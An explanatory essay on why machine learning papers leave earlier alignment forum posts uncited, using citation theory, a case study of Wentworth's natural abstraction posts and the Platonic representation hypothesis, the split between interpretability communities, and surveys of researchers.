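# Why machine learning papers leave earlier alignment forum posts uncited

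## What is a missing citation, and how could its cause be identified?

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence act in accordance with human values. Much of its early discussion took place outside universities, on websites where researchers and amateurs post essays. Some of those essays contain ideas that later appear in machine learning papers, which only sometimes cite them. A reference list alone can show that a citation is missing but not why, though people who notice the gap tend to assume quickly that the authors did not know about the essay, did not look for it, or looked down on its source.

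### The two forums and the path of a paper

LessWrong is the main forum of the rationalist community, which grew up around the site and its writings on reasoning and AI risk. Anyone can create an account and post, and readers vote and comment, often within hours. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the publication Transformer, many alignment researchers now gather there, though the site also carries posts on transhumanism and other subjects far from machine learning.

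The AI Alignment Forum is a more selective offshoot of LessWrong. Anyone can read it, but only members can post to it directly. Moderators give membership to people who have earned "significant trust" from existing members, for instance by writing a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong. A job in alignment is not enough. Everyone else posts on LessWrong, and a member or moderator may then promote the piece to the Alignment Forum. Everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong. Below, "forum post" means a piece on either site. Neither site requires peer review, in which other researchers assess a paper before a conference or journal accepts it.

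A machine learning paper usually appears first as a preprint, which the authors post on the public server arXiv before or without peer review. They then submit it to a conference, whose reviewers may ask for changes, and a final version follows if the conference accepts it. Even the fastest conferences take about three months, Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research told Transformer, and by then many people have already seen the important papers on social media. Readers of the preprint can point out a missing source while the authors can still change the references, and so can reviewers, whose conferences have their own rules about which earlier work authors must discuss. Comparing an early version with a late one is therefore one of the few ways to see how authors respond to an omission.

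### What a citation does

A citation gives credit. It also places a claim among earlier claims and lets readers check it, as Radu and Rocher (2026) note in *Attributing and situating knowledge cannot be left to language models*. The sociologist Robert Merton, quoted in Nicolaisen's review of citation theories, *Citation Analysis*, similarly distinguished the cognitive role of references, which is to trace where knowledge came from and guide readers to it, from their moral role of repaying intellectual debts. Authors also use citations to give context, criticise earlier work and distinguish their own contribution from it, according to *How status of research papers affects the way they are read*.

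The cognitive and moral sides of citation do not always occur together. Suppose an author finishes a paper, learns of a forum post with the same idea, and adds it to the references. Readers gain a pointer to earlier work, but the author took nothing from the post. The information scientist Manfred Kochen observed in *How Well Do We Acknowledge Intellectual Debts?* (1987) that recommending a work one has not read makes a bibliography a better guide but not a more honest record of the sources used.

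Whether an independent discoverer has done anything wrong depends on whether one stresses influence or priority. *Frequency of and strength of motives in referencing* quotes the American Chemical Society's 2006 guidelines, which ask authors to cite publications "influential in determining the nature of the reported work". That rule does not require citing a post that never reached the author, directly or through other people, because the post had no influence. Kochen left open whether an independent discoverer owes a debt, but held that an author who does owe one cannot plead ignorance of it. Kochen proposed "reasonable and proper effort" to find out who came first as a workable standard, and expected the standard to rise as search tools improved.

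Here, an *antecedent* is an earlier text that states substantially the same idea, method or result as a later paper. A paper has a *missing citation* when its reference list omits an antecedent so close that a fair account of earlier work would include it. This definition is based on what readers need, so a paper can have a missing citation even if its authors took nothing from anyone.

### Four situations behind the same gap

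A missing citation can have any of four causes, which all look the same in the reference list. The author may never have seen the post, may have read it and judged it irrelevant, or may have used it without citing it. The author may also have given *indirect credit* by citing a later paper or survey that presents the idea, instead of the post where it first appeared.

Some citations are missing because the author never saw the post, which can happen in several ways. Two of the four failures that Kochen listed as causes of missing citations apply here: nobody searched, or somebody searched badly. An author can also get the idea from a talk, or from a colleague who had read the post, and truthfully report never having seen it. This doesn't count as independent discovery, which means reaching the idea without encountering the earlier text or anything derived from it. The difference matters in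 disputes such as the one over the Platonic representation hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that different neural networks converge on similar representations of the world.

An outsider can trace indirect credit, at least when the cited paper's own references name the post. Such credit may not be enough if intellectual debt is transitive, as Kochen held, so that whoever owes a debt to a paper also owes one to that paper's source. Taken strictly, this would oblige authors to cite back without end, and Kochen conceded that patient historical work often turns up an obscure forerunner to a famous discovery. Practice is looser. One respondent to Kochen's survey called mathematics fairly careful about credit and added that its authors often cite survey articles instead of the originals.

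To distinguish an author who dismissed a post from one who used it without citing it, a reader needs evidence from outside the paper, such as a comment the author left under the post or an earlier paper in which the same author cited it. Asking the author directly is of limited help. Nicolaisen argues that people are partly unaware of why they cite one source and not another, so asking them cannot reveal their actual reasons. This is probably right for judgements of relevance, but it seems too strong for matters of fact, such as whether someone had ever opened a page.

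### What each explanation predicts

Authors may not know that the posts exist, or may look for earlier work and not find them. They may think that only peer-reviewed work belongs in a reference list. They may want to keep their distance from the rationalist community and from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources and is a major source of funding for AI safety work. They may also gain from leaving out a post that would weaken their claim that an idea, method or result is new. Alternatively, they may not have owed a citation, because they reached the idea independently or took it from another source.

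Over many papers these accounts lead one to expect different patterns. The predictions below are inferences from the explanations, not findings.

| Explanation | Prediction | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Authors add the citation when someone tells them of the post | Versions of a paper from before and after the notice |
| Poor search | Authors omit posts mainly where forum and academic vocabulary differ | Posts that share the paper's terms, against posts with terms of their own |
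| Peer-review norm | Authors omit all unreviewed sources alike | Forum posts, against preprints, theses and company blogs |
| Distance from the community | Authors cite other blogs but not forum posts | Forum posts, against equally relevant posts elsewhere |
| Novelty-seeking | Authors omit the closest antecedents most | Near-identical posts, against loosely related ones |
| No debt | Authors omit comparable academic antecedents just as often | Forum posts, against academic papers with the same idea |

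If an author adds a citation after a public complaint, that doesn't prove they were unaware of the post. An author who left it out on purpose would probably add it too, because refusing would look worse. A refusal is more informative because it shows that something other than ignorance now keeps the post out, though the reason may just be an honest judgement that the post is irrelevant.

The comparison with other blogs can also mislead, since a researcher may cite a company's blog and no forum post merely because colleagues share the company's blog. Complaints about missing citations can exaggerate novelty-seeking. People complain when a paper omits a near-identical post but rarely when it omits a loosely related one, so any collection of complaints will make it seem that authors omit the closest work most. A fair test would choose the posts before checking who cited them.

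The last row needs a baseline for how often authors also miss academic work. Complaints about uncited forum posts don't measure this, and researchers also complain in the opposite direction. Transformer reports that some natural language processing researchers object that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal workings, do not engage with mainstream academic venues and so "rediscover" existing methods.

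### How ignorance hides the other causes

Before a post can appear among the references, the author has to know of it, judge it relevant and be willing to name it. Research on citing uses similar stages: Tahamtan and Bornmann (2017), in *Core Elements in the Process of Citing Publications*, follow documents through selection, reading and citation. As a formula:

chance of citation = chance of knowing × chance of judging relevant × chance of being willing

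In an invented example, 30% of authors know a post, 60% of those think it relevant, and 80% of those are willing to cite it. The chance of a citation is then 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.144, or about 14%. If 90% of authors knew the post, the chance would rise to about 43%. If only 30% knew it but all were willing to cite relevant posts, the chance would be only 18%.

Out of 100 papers with the original numbers, 70 have authors who never heard of the post, and another 12 have authors who knew of it but thought it irrelevant. Between three and four have authors who knew of it and thought it relevant but were unwilling to cite it, so unwillingness accounts for about 4% of the omissions. If the probability of knowing about the post rises to 0.9 and nothing else changes, that share rises to about 19%. Authors are no more reluctant than before, but more of them know of the post and think it relevant, so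 reluctance can affect more papers.

When few authors know of a post, the effects of other causes are small and hard to detect. Suppose a strong prejudice against the forums cut willingness in half, from 0.8 to 0.4. In a sample of 50 papers, with knowledge at 0.3, expected citations would fall from about seven to about four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With knowledge at 0.9, they would fall from about 22 to about 11. A study of motives should therefore look at authors who demonstrably knew the post, because for them the knowledge factor is 1.

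The formula separates causes that can overlap in practice. A researcher who dislikes the rationalist community is unlikely to read its forum, so distance can cause ignorance, and "I had never seen it" can be true without being the whole explanation. Reputation can also affect whether an author takes a source seriously. Tahamtan and Bornmann report that authors often judge a document's quality by the prestige of its journal, its authors and their institutions, and by whether others have already cited it. One study in their overview compared 67,578 pairs of healthcare studies, matched by topic and age, and found that the studies authors chose to cite had about three times as many citations as those they passed over. Part of that gap may reflect real differences in quality. But a forum post has no journal behind it and often few academic citations, so authors may overlook it before they consciously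 apply a rule about peer review.

### What authors leave uncited in other fields

The best-known measurement of uncited influence is in *Quantitative measures of communication in science* (1986), by Michael and Barbara MacRoberts, two biologists who distrusted citation counts as a way to evaluate research. They concluded that very little of the influence on the papers they examined appeared in the references. According to Nicolaisen, they rebuilt the bibliographies that 15 randomly selected papers on the history of genetics needed, and found that the papers had 216 of at least 719 required references, or 30%. The share for single papers ranged from zero to 64%. The sample is small, and the MacRobertses decided for themselves what counted as an influence.

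Their later work on biogeography is more relevant to forum posts. Most influence again went uncited, but the omissions followed a pattern. MacRoberts and MacRoberts (2010) found in *Problems of citation analysis* that authors cite some types of influential article but not others, and that they make extensive use of work that is rarely cited. So a whole class of sources can go unacknowledged even in a field where the rationalist community plays no part.

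Surveys of readers suggest that fewer citations are missing. Kochen sent questionnaires to 60 mathematicians, historians and psychologists at one American university and got 21 usable replies. Ten said that the last article they had read omitted relevant earlier work. On average they thought that 30% of the articles they read had such omissions, though their answers varied widely. From this Kochen estimated, very roughly, that authors fail to cite about a tenth of what they should, whereas the MacRobertses' figure implies 70%. Much of the difference probably arises because readers notice when an important paper is absent, while the MacRobertses tried to trace every influence they could find in the text. Missing citations as defined here are closer to what Kochen's readers noticed.

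People whose own work goes uncited are angrier. Grant, in *Citation amnesia*, reports a survey of about 550 respondents by the magazine The Scientist. In it, 85% called omitted citations in the life sciences a serious or potentially serious problem, and 72% said that later papers had regularly or frequently ignored their own work. Readers chose whether to answer, and those with a grievance had more reason to, so the percentages can't be used as estimates for scientists in general. The comments are more useful because they give many of the same explanations as those for uncited forum posts, though they aren't about forums. One respondent had searched hard and still missed a paper too new for the database. Another said that researchers presume papers in lesser journals to be second-rate and find them easy to ignore. A third believed that several papers in prominent journals would not have been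 accepted if they had cited the earlier work. These comments are first-hand, but they come mostly from people whose work went uncited and who are guessing at someone else's motives.

There is less evidence from the people who leave citations out. The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole wrote in 1972 that such omissions rarely come from malice and more often from oversight or lack of awareness. Nicolaisen quotes this as an example of what early theorists assumed, and notes that nobody tested the underlying theory until the 1980s. When researchers began asking authors about their motives, they asked about the references that authors had included. Terrence Brooks, for example, had 26 researchers at the University of Iowa rate their motives for 900 references. Persuasion was the most common motive and giving credit the least important. If that holds for machine learning, an author might leave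 out a forum post without any hostility, because an unreviewed web page does little to persuade a reviewer.

Some evidence points the other way. A study of papers on celestial masers, a topic in astrophysics, found that authors cited what was relevant to their subject and seemed to care little who had written it, although two critics doubted the method. Henk Moed and Eugene Garfield found that authors with short reference lists cite proportionally fewer "authoritative" documents, whereas the persuasion theory predicts more. Both studies drew on the ordinary scientific literature and did not test how authors treat unreviewed posts. Bornmann and Daniel (2008) reviewed the whole body of work in *What do citation counts measure?* and judged the results scarcely reliable, because the studies differ so much in design and are so hard to replicate.

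Individual cases at least show that authors can innocently miss even closely related papers. In Scientific American's *The pain of not getting cited*, a researcher recalls asking an author about a missing reference to one of only about three papers ever published on their subject. The author apologised and said he would have cited the paper had he known of it. It had appeared in an obscure journal with no online presence. The researcher also describes an author who was embarrassed to learn of an earlier paper essentially identical to his own in layout, theme and conclusions.

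## Could the authors have reached the idea without the post?

An author can innocently miss a post only if there is another way to reach the same idea. This is easiest to judge by comparing a single pair of texts. The alignment researcher John Wentworth developed the natural abstraction hypothesis in a series of forum posts. In May 2024, four MIT researchers published the Platonic representation hypothesis, which resembles it, without citing him. Anyone can confirm the resemblance and the missing citation by checking the texts and their bibliographies. Readers can only infer how the MIT researchers reached their idea, because no documented statement by them explains the omission.

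### Two claims about convergence

LessWrong's index page *Natural Abstraction* lists posts by Wentworth on abstraction from December 2019 onwards. The page's definition of the natural abstraction hypothesis comes from an April 2021 post and has two parts. The first is that the physical world "abstracts well", meaning that for most systems, the information that matters far away is a small summary, and these summaries are the concepts people typically use. For example, predicting what a gear will do to the rest of a machine requires its angle of rotation and almost nothing about its atoms. The second part is that a wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same summaries.

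Three years later, in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks with different training data and objectives are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". A network turns each input into a list of numbers, its representation, and treats inputs with similar lists as alike. They argued that a photograph and its caption are both projections of the same world, like the shadows in Plato's cave, and that larger models trained on more tasks recover more of that world.

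| | Wentworth's posts | Huh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who converges | Many kinds of mind, humans and AI included | Neural networks, across designs, tasks and types of data |
| On what | Small summaries of the information that matters far away | The same pattern of similarities between inputs |
| Why | The physical world has such summaries | There is one underlying reality, and scale, more tasks and a bias towards simple solutions push models towards it |
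| Human concepts | The summaries are the concepts people use | Networks also resemble brains, but human concepts are not the endpoint |
| Support | Arguments, theorems and toy models | Measurements, a survey of earlier experiments and a proof for an idealised world |
| Practical interest | Whether an AI will share the concepts in which people express their values | Training on mixed data, translating between images and text, perhaps fewer false statements |

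The first three rows share the idea that different learners end up with similar internal descriptions because they learn about the same world. But Wentworth's summaries are useful because they discard nearly everything, while Huh and colleagues expect representations to capture more information as models grow. The two hypotheses are therefore closely related but not the same.

### What each has that the other lacks

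The paper mainly adds measurement. Huh and colleagues took 78 vision models and 1,000 photographs of places. For each photograph, they listed the ten others that a model represented most similarly, and counted how many of those ten also appeared on another model's list. They averaged this share across the photographs to get a score between 0 and 1. Models that did well on more of 19 image classification tasks agreed more with one another than weaker models did.

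Huh and colleagues then took 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions and gave vision models only the images and language models only the captions. Even so, the better a language model was at predicting text, the better its lists of neighbours matched those of the vision models. The scores reached only 0.16, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that means strong or weak agreement. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives a formula for the expected score of two unrelated representations, which here is 10/1,023, or about 0.01. So 0.16 is well above chance, although Huh and colleagues reported the best match among many pairs of layers, which raises the chance level somewhat.

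Their mathematical argument concerns an idealised world of separate events, which pictures and words both record without loss. A network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. It does this best when the similarity between its representations of observations a and b equals, up to a constant,

log [ P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

Statisticians call this quantity pointwise mutual information. If two colours each make up 10% of observations and together form 5% of the neighbouring pairs, its value is log(0.05/(0.1 × 0.1)) = log 5. Every event in this world has one picture and one description, so the probabilities are the same for pictures and descriptions, and a network trained on either learns the same similarities. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the proof holds only if no observation loses information, which is rarely true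 of captions.

The posts pursued a question that the paper does not ask: when can one mind be sure that its concept has a counterpart in another mind? A post of December 2023, *Natural Latents: The Math*, took this up five months before the paper appeared. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, later gave a formal answer. Suppose two agents make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. A hidden variable Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

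mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0

Mediation means that Λ accounts for every connection between the two parts. H measures remaining uncertainty, so redundancy means that you can determine Λ from either part alone. Temperature nearly meets both conditions for two distant portions of a gas. You can measure it with a thermometer in either portion, and once you know it, the molecules in one portion tell you almost nothing more about those in the other.

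If one agent's variable is natural and the other agent's variable satisfies mediation, the first is a function of the second, because everything X₁ and X₂ share must pass through the second variable, and the first variable is something they share. The converse also holds. The second agent might use X₁ or X₂ itself as its variable, so a variable that can't be recovered from each of them alone has no guaranteed counterpart. Both results still hold with small errors. They show when concepts must be translatable, but not that any actual network has learned such concepts. For evidence of that, Wentworth and Lorell turn to experiments, including the one by Huh and colleagues.

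### What the reference list omits

Huh and colleagues cite neither Wentworth nor two academic precursors. In 2015 Li and colleagues asked whether networks trained from different random starting points learn the same features, and called this convergent learning. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues proposed in the online journal Distill that different networks form similar features and similar circuits connecting them. They called this idea universality and described their evidence as anecdotal. Both works are about neural networks, so they are closer in subject to Huh and colleagues' paper than Wentworth's posts are.

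The authors also left out two academic versions of the idea, which weakens any explanation that depends on something specific to the forum, such as its obscurity, lack of peer review or community.

The paper does cite, on a rough count, five other close academic antecedents. Lenc and Vedaldi joined the early layers of one vision network to the late layers of another in 2015 and found that the hybrid still worked. Bansal and colleagues described an "Anna Karenina scenario" in 2021, in which all successful networks represent the world in the same way. The other three are by Moschella and colleagues, Dravid and colleagues, and Cao and Yamins. The paper omits two close academic antecedents, so its omission rate is 29%. At that rate, it would be unremarkable for the paper to omit one forum research programme as well. The true rate is probably lower, because critics checked for Li and Olah on the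 suspicion that they had been omitted, and nobody has compiled a full list of antecedents. Still, one omission in one paper is too little evidence to show that publishing on a forum affected whether the work was cited.

The list contains preprints, a doctoral thesis, code repositories and a blog post by Meta, so it doesn't suggest a blanket rule against unreviewed sources either. But the blog post and repositories are cited for models and tools, so they are weak evidence of how the authors would treat a blog post that contained a similar idea.

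Wentworth and Lorell's own bibliography has five entries: an article by the philosopher Quine, a textbook on causality, a paper on interpretable features in language models, Huh and colleagues, and a company's blog post about merging models. It omits Li and Olah and all of Wentworth's forum posts, although a footnote gives the address of Wentworth's LessWrong profile. Wentworth obviously knew of the posts and had no reason to look down on them. Researchers can therefore leave an idea's forum origins out of a short reference list even when they know about them and aren't hostile to them.

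### Paths that do not pass through the forum

Much of the paper's argument can be traced to its authors' earlier work. In 2014, five years before the oldest of Wentworth's posts on the LessWrong index, Phillip Isola, one of the four authors, co-wrote a paper that used pointwise mutual information to find object boundaries in images. Isola's 2015 thesis was about discovering the structure of what we perceive from what occurs together in space and time. Minyoung Huh, the first author, had published on deep networks' tendency to prefer simple solutions, which is one of the paper's three reasons for convergence. The paper credits Cao and Yamins with another of the reasons, that few representations can serve many tasks at once.

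Other researchers had also reached similar ideas. Li wrote about convergent learning in 2015, Olah about universality in 2020, Wentworth about natural abstractions starting around the same time, and Bansal about the Anna Karenina scenario in 2021. Huh and colleagues describe Maniparambil and colleagues' 2024 study of the similarity between vision and language models as concurrent with their own. Some of these researchers had read one another's work, so these are not all separate discoveries. But when an idea comes up this often, a well-read group could plausibly reach it without reading any particular source.

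That makes independent discovery likely but doesn't prove it, because the idea could still have reached the authors second-hand. Wentworth had explained the hypothesis on a podcast in May 2022. In June 2023 a LessWrong user posted a link to the paper by Dravid and colleagues, which the LessWrong index now lists under natural abstraction and which Huh and colleagues later cited. A commenter from interpretability research had pointed out under another forum post that very similar ideas were called "universality" and "convergent learning". By 2024, somebody who had followed those discussions could have mentioned the idea after a talk or summarised it on social media without a link.

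Ideas do enter papers through reviews and conversations. Huh and colleagues thank their anonymous reviewers for an example used in the paper, the difficulty of conveying "I believe in the freedom of speech" in an image. They also thank nine colleagues for discussions. Readers know where the example came from only because the authors recorded it. The authors could not have acknowledged an influence that nobody remembered, but there is no evidence of one here.

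### When an idea becomes too familiar to cite

A source can also go uncited because everyone knows the idea. Physicists, for example, write about general relativity without citing Einstein's 1915 paper. Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation" and considered it the highest form of acknowledgement.

Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, measured how often physics papers use an idea without citing the work that introduced it. They used a statistical model of the papers' full text to find phrases, such as "quantum discord", that specialists associate with particular founding papers. They counted a *hidden citation* when a paper used such a phrase but cited none of its founding papers. Across 343 topics, founding papers averaged 0.98 hidden citations for every explicit one. The 1981 paper that introduced cosmic inflation had 8.8. Meng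 and colleagues call the figures for single papers provisional because their method assigns credit to topics and then divides it among papers.

As a topic's founding work ages, papers that mention the topic become less likely to cite that work, with the probability falling by about 20% over 20 years. The probability is also lower for topics that papers discuss more (a correlation of −0.61), but it is almost unrelated to how many citations the founding work already has (0.02).

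Many hidden citations come with indirect credit. In three of the four topics that Meng and colleagues examined closely, around 60% of hidden citations were in papers that cited another paper which cited the founding work. For AdS/CFT, a correspondence between gravity and quantum field theory, the paper most often cited instead was a review co-written by the founders.

Hidden citation is a poor explanation for the missing Wentworth reference. A hidden citation requires the text to name the idea, and Huh and colleagues do not use the phrase "natural abstraction". Obliteration happens to ideas that a whole field takes for granted, and Wentworth's term probably never had that status in machine learning. Hidden citation fits Li and Olah a little better, since by 2024 many researchers had reported that networks resemble one another. Huh and colleagues even write of "a level of universality" in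 how models represent data. But "universality" is too common a word to count as credit to Olah, just as Meng and colleagues found "quantum mechanics" too general to identify one founding paper.

Indirect credit is also more plausible for the two academic works. Readers who look up papers on network similarity can follow the references back to earlier work on the subject. They could reach Wentworth's posts this way only through a paper that cites those posts, and Wentworth and Lorell's paper does not.

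### Whom the papers of 2026 credit

Researchers writing later have had two more years to find the posts. Gröger and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the same conference as the original, do not cite Wentworth, Li or Olah. They do cite a 2025 paper with "convergent learning" in its title, so the term appears in their bibliography without its originators. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, question whether similarity between networks can support claims about reality. They cite Olah's 2020 article, but as an example of mechanistic interpretability, and do not cite Wentworth or Li.

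Other papers cite Huh and colleagues when introducing convergence. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) credits them with formulating the hypothesis, and *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) calls it the best example of the view that different systems converge on one representation. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that models converge on the structure of language, and defines this proposal partly by contrast with theirs. A November survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), does cite Olah's article as evidence that attention patterns, features and circuits recur across models.

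The titles suggest one reason why a single paper gets the credit. The 2024 hypothesis has a memorable name taken from Plato, and its successors have borrowed from Aristotle and Wittgenstein. Meng and colleagues found that a work gathers hidden citations only if the field links it to an exclusive phrase. The same may be true of ordinary citations. Once "Platonic representation hypothesis" is the standard name for convergence, citing Huh and colleagues may seem sufficient, and an author has little reason to search for earlier versions. This is an inference from a handful of papers, and it would explain why earlier academic work goes uncited as well as forum posts.

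### How close does an antecedent have to be?

One objection is that the posts were not antecedents. Wentworth made a broad, loosely stated claim, while Huh and colleagues measured something, and researchers who measure a result don't owe credit to everyone who guessed it earlier.

LessWrong users have debated the reverse complaint, that alignment researchers ignore academic work. One commenter replied that this can be like asking why a paper on human psychology does not cite research on mice. Psychologists should know that such research exists, the commenter said, but not every paper needs a paragraph on it. The commenter thought the case for citing was stronger when earlier researchers had tried to solve the same problem, because readers then need a comparison. The person who made the complaint answered that authors don't have to cite everything relevant, but should search briefly for similar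 keywords and address any closely related work they find.

The first standard favours Li and Olah over Wentworth, because Li and Olah studied neural networks, as Huh and colleagues did. Wentworth's posts make a broader claim about all minds, of which neural networks are one kind. The keyword standard also favours Li and Olah, because "convergent" and "universality" are closer to the paper's vocabulary than "natural abstraction" is.

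The objection holds for the measurements. Wentworth's definition does not imply that ten-neighbour lists will overlap more in stronger models, and readers can understand that result without the posts. The objection is weaker for the hypothesis, which is what many later papers cite. Gröger and colleagues list the work as a position paper, a format for arguing a view. They also found that part of the evidence did not hold up. They shuffled the pairing of images and captions to see how much similarity arises by chance, then corrected the scores for 204 pairs of models. On one common measure of overall similarity, the correlation with a language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for shared neighbours it stayed near 0.85. Papers kept citing the broad hypothesis even as its empirical support narrowed. If a paper earns credit for stating an idea, an earlier statement of that idea is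 relevant too.

Huh and colleagues' introduction relates the hypothesis to Plato's cave, to *Anna Karenina* and to convergent realism, the philosophical view that successive scientific theories approach the truth, so they did not require antecedents to be precise or measured. A sentence on natural abstractions would have fitted there. By the reader-based definition, then, the posts are an antecedent of the hypothesis, and leaving them out is a mild case of a missing citation. Li and Olah have a stronger claim than the posts to be cited in the same paragraph. Under the American Chemical Society's influence rule, though, Huh and colleagues needed to cite Wentworth only if they got the idea from the posts, and nothing on record shows that they did.

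## Do machine learning researchers know the posts exist?

Nobody has recorded whether Huh and colleagues had seen Wentworth's posts before they wrote their paper. There is better evidence about researchers in natural language processing (NLP), who were already studying the insides of language models when a second community took up the same work on forums and chat servers. Saphra and Wiegreffe report in *Mechanistic?* (2024), their history of the split, that many of these researchers did not know the second community was growing.

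### Two communities studying the same models

By 2016, NLP researchers were publishing studies of how neural networks represent grammar. In 2018 they held the first BlackboxNLP workshop, which quickly became one of the most popular workshops at Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences. In 2020 the ACL gave interpretability its own track at the main conference.

Mechanistic interpretability began in computer vision. Chris Olah coined the term in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect how a network classifies an image. In 2021 Olah and other researchers who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic turned to language models. Their approach had been new in vision, but Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that in language it continued what NLP researchers were already doing.

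Until mid-2023, most mechanistic interpretability research appeared on blogs, on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, on Discord and Slack, or at invite-only workshops. Little of it reached arXiv or academic venues, so an academic who followed only arXiv and the ACL conferences would have missed most of it. Some alignment researchers argued against publishing because they thought the findings could speed up the development of dangerous AI capabilities. Forum users may also have assumed that academics were absent from the forums because they weren't interested.

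Saphra and Wiegreffe sorted papers by who wrote them, not by method. They counted a paper as mechanistic if its lead authors had entered the field through the mechanistic or alignment community, and as NLP interpretability if its lead authors had close ties to the ACL community. Because these categories are defined by social ties, they can't prove that the two groups moved in separate circles. Saphra and Wiegreffe separately claim that many academics were unaware, but they give no count to support this.

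Their paper is a history by two people who had worked on the NLP side. They discussed it with Olah, with Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, and with Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, so people from both communities had a chance to object. That makes it good testimony about what happened, but it isn't a survey and doesn't measure how common unawareness was. If it's right, people could study the internals of language models for a living without knowing that a forum community was doing the same. Machine learning researchers in more distant specialities probably knew even less, but this is an inference.

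### The same omission in the other direction

Lack of peer review is probably not the only reason academics left out forum posts, because NLP researchers complained that authors from the forum side also failed to cite peer-reviewed papers.

In 2023 Belinkov welcomed a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others on "representation engineering", a set of methods for reading and controlling the concepts a language model represents internally. But Belinkov objected that it failed "to engage with a large body of work" from about the previous five years, including direct precedents and better baselines. Saphra and Wiegreffe collected similar complaints. One researcher joked that it was the time of year for reinventing probing, which means training a simple classifier on a network's internal activity to find out what information it contains. These complaints come from people whose own field went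 uncited, so they are evidence that the omissions annoyed experts, but not of how common the omissions were.

Zou later answered a similar criticism on LessWrong. Zou agreed that probing was one technique within the paper's framework, but said that the paper's own method often needs no labelled examples and that ordinary probes often generalise badly. The reply doesn't settle what the authors had read. Somebody else had to post it because Zou, though lead author of a paper that Saphra and Wiegreffe group with the mechanistic community, had no account on LessWrong, that community's best-known forum. But anyone can read the site without an account.

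Other cases give more direct evidence of ignorance. A LessWrong user recalled a discussion there of Daniel Dewey's paper on AI systems that learn what to value. Someone linked a doctoral thesis from about 2003 that already contained the fundamental idea. The user said this happened because the group hadn't looked at academic work before starting. This is one person's account, but it is a first-hand admission of ignorance, which is rare in disputes about credit.

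Teaching materials can pass such gaps on to newcomers. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often start their account of language-model research in 2021 or 2022, which leaves out the first five years of NLP work. A guide by Nanda credited a 2022 paper with activation patching, a technique that copies internal activity from one run of a network into another to see what changes, though two academic groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. One interpretability researcher wrote on the Alignment Forum that people in AI safety often advised junior researchers to start projects right away and not focus much on the literature.

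Separate reading habits would explain the omissions in both directions. People cite what they have read, and they read what their colleagues share and what appears at the venues they attend. Neither a rule against unreviewed sources nor an academic's wish to avoid the rationalist community can explain why authors omit peer-reviewed papers.

But the symmetry doesn't rule out those causes for the academics' omissions, because the two sides may have omitted each other's work for different reasons. Each side might also look down on the other, and authors on either side can gain by appearing original. The ACL papers were also easier to find, since they were in public archives, while some of the mechanistic work was on chat servers or available only by invitation.

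At least one omission on the forum side may have been made knowingly. The researcher who described the advice to juniors also criticised Olah and colleagues' 2020 article, which used the word "polysemantic" for neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Academics had long studied a closely related problem under the name "entanglement". According to this critic, the article mentions that research without citing any of it, although its authors seem to have known the literature.

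Machine learning researchers can also overlook work from neighbouring fields that appears at peer-reviewed conferences rather than on forums. Saphra found that over three times as many papers at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) referenced CVPR, a computer vision conference, as referenced any conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Some of that gap must reflect relevance, since much machine learning research at the time concerned images.

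### What surveys have asked researchers

Surveys have mostly measured whether researchers know certain concepts. A researcher can know a concept without having visited the forum where people discussed it, and even someone who reads the forum may not have seen a particular post.

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, 92 of them selected from submissions to two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. About 76% had heard of AI safety in some form, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Gates also said in a comment under *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* that most interviewees hadn't heard of AI alignment. Researchers who didn't know the phrase are unlikely to have read the AI Alignment Forum regularly.

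For a more detailed survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 took part. Field asked them "How familiar are you with the following theoretical AI concepts?" and included a matching question about standard machine learning. The five answers ranged from "Never heard of it" through "Heard of it" to "Know it well". The table gives the share who chose one of the two lowest answers.

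| Concept | All respondents | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI systems more capable than people) | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence (agents with different goals tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation) | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (AI should do what humanity would want if wiser and better informed) | 77% | 80% |
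| Logistic regression | 2% | 0% |
| Markov random fields | 41% | 44% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | 43% | 26% |

The abstract of Field's paper states that only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. The detailed results imply that 37% knew at least a little about it.

The last two rows, which cover ideas from ordinary machine learning courses, serve as a baseline. About two in five respondents had little or no familiarity with these ideas, so specialists often don't know what other specialists consider basic. More respondents had heard of the alignment problem than knew those two ideas in any depth. The other three safety concepts are less familiar, but the gap is smaller than the safety figures alone suggest.

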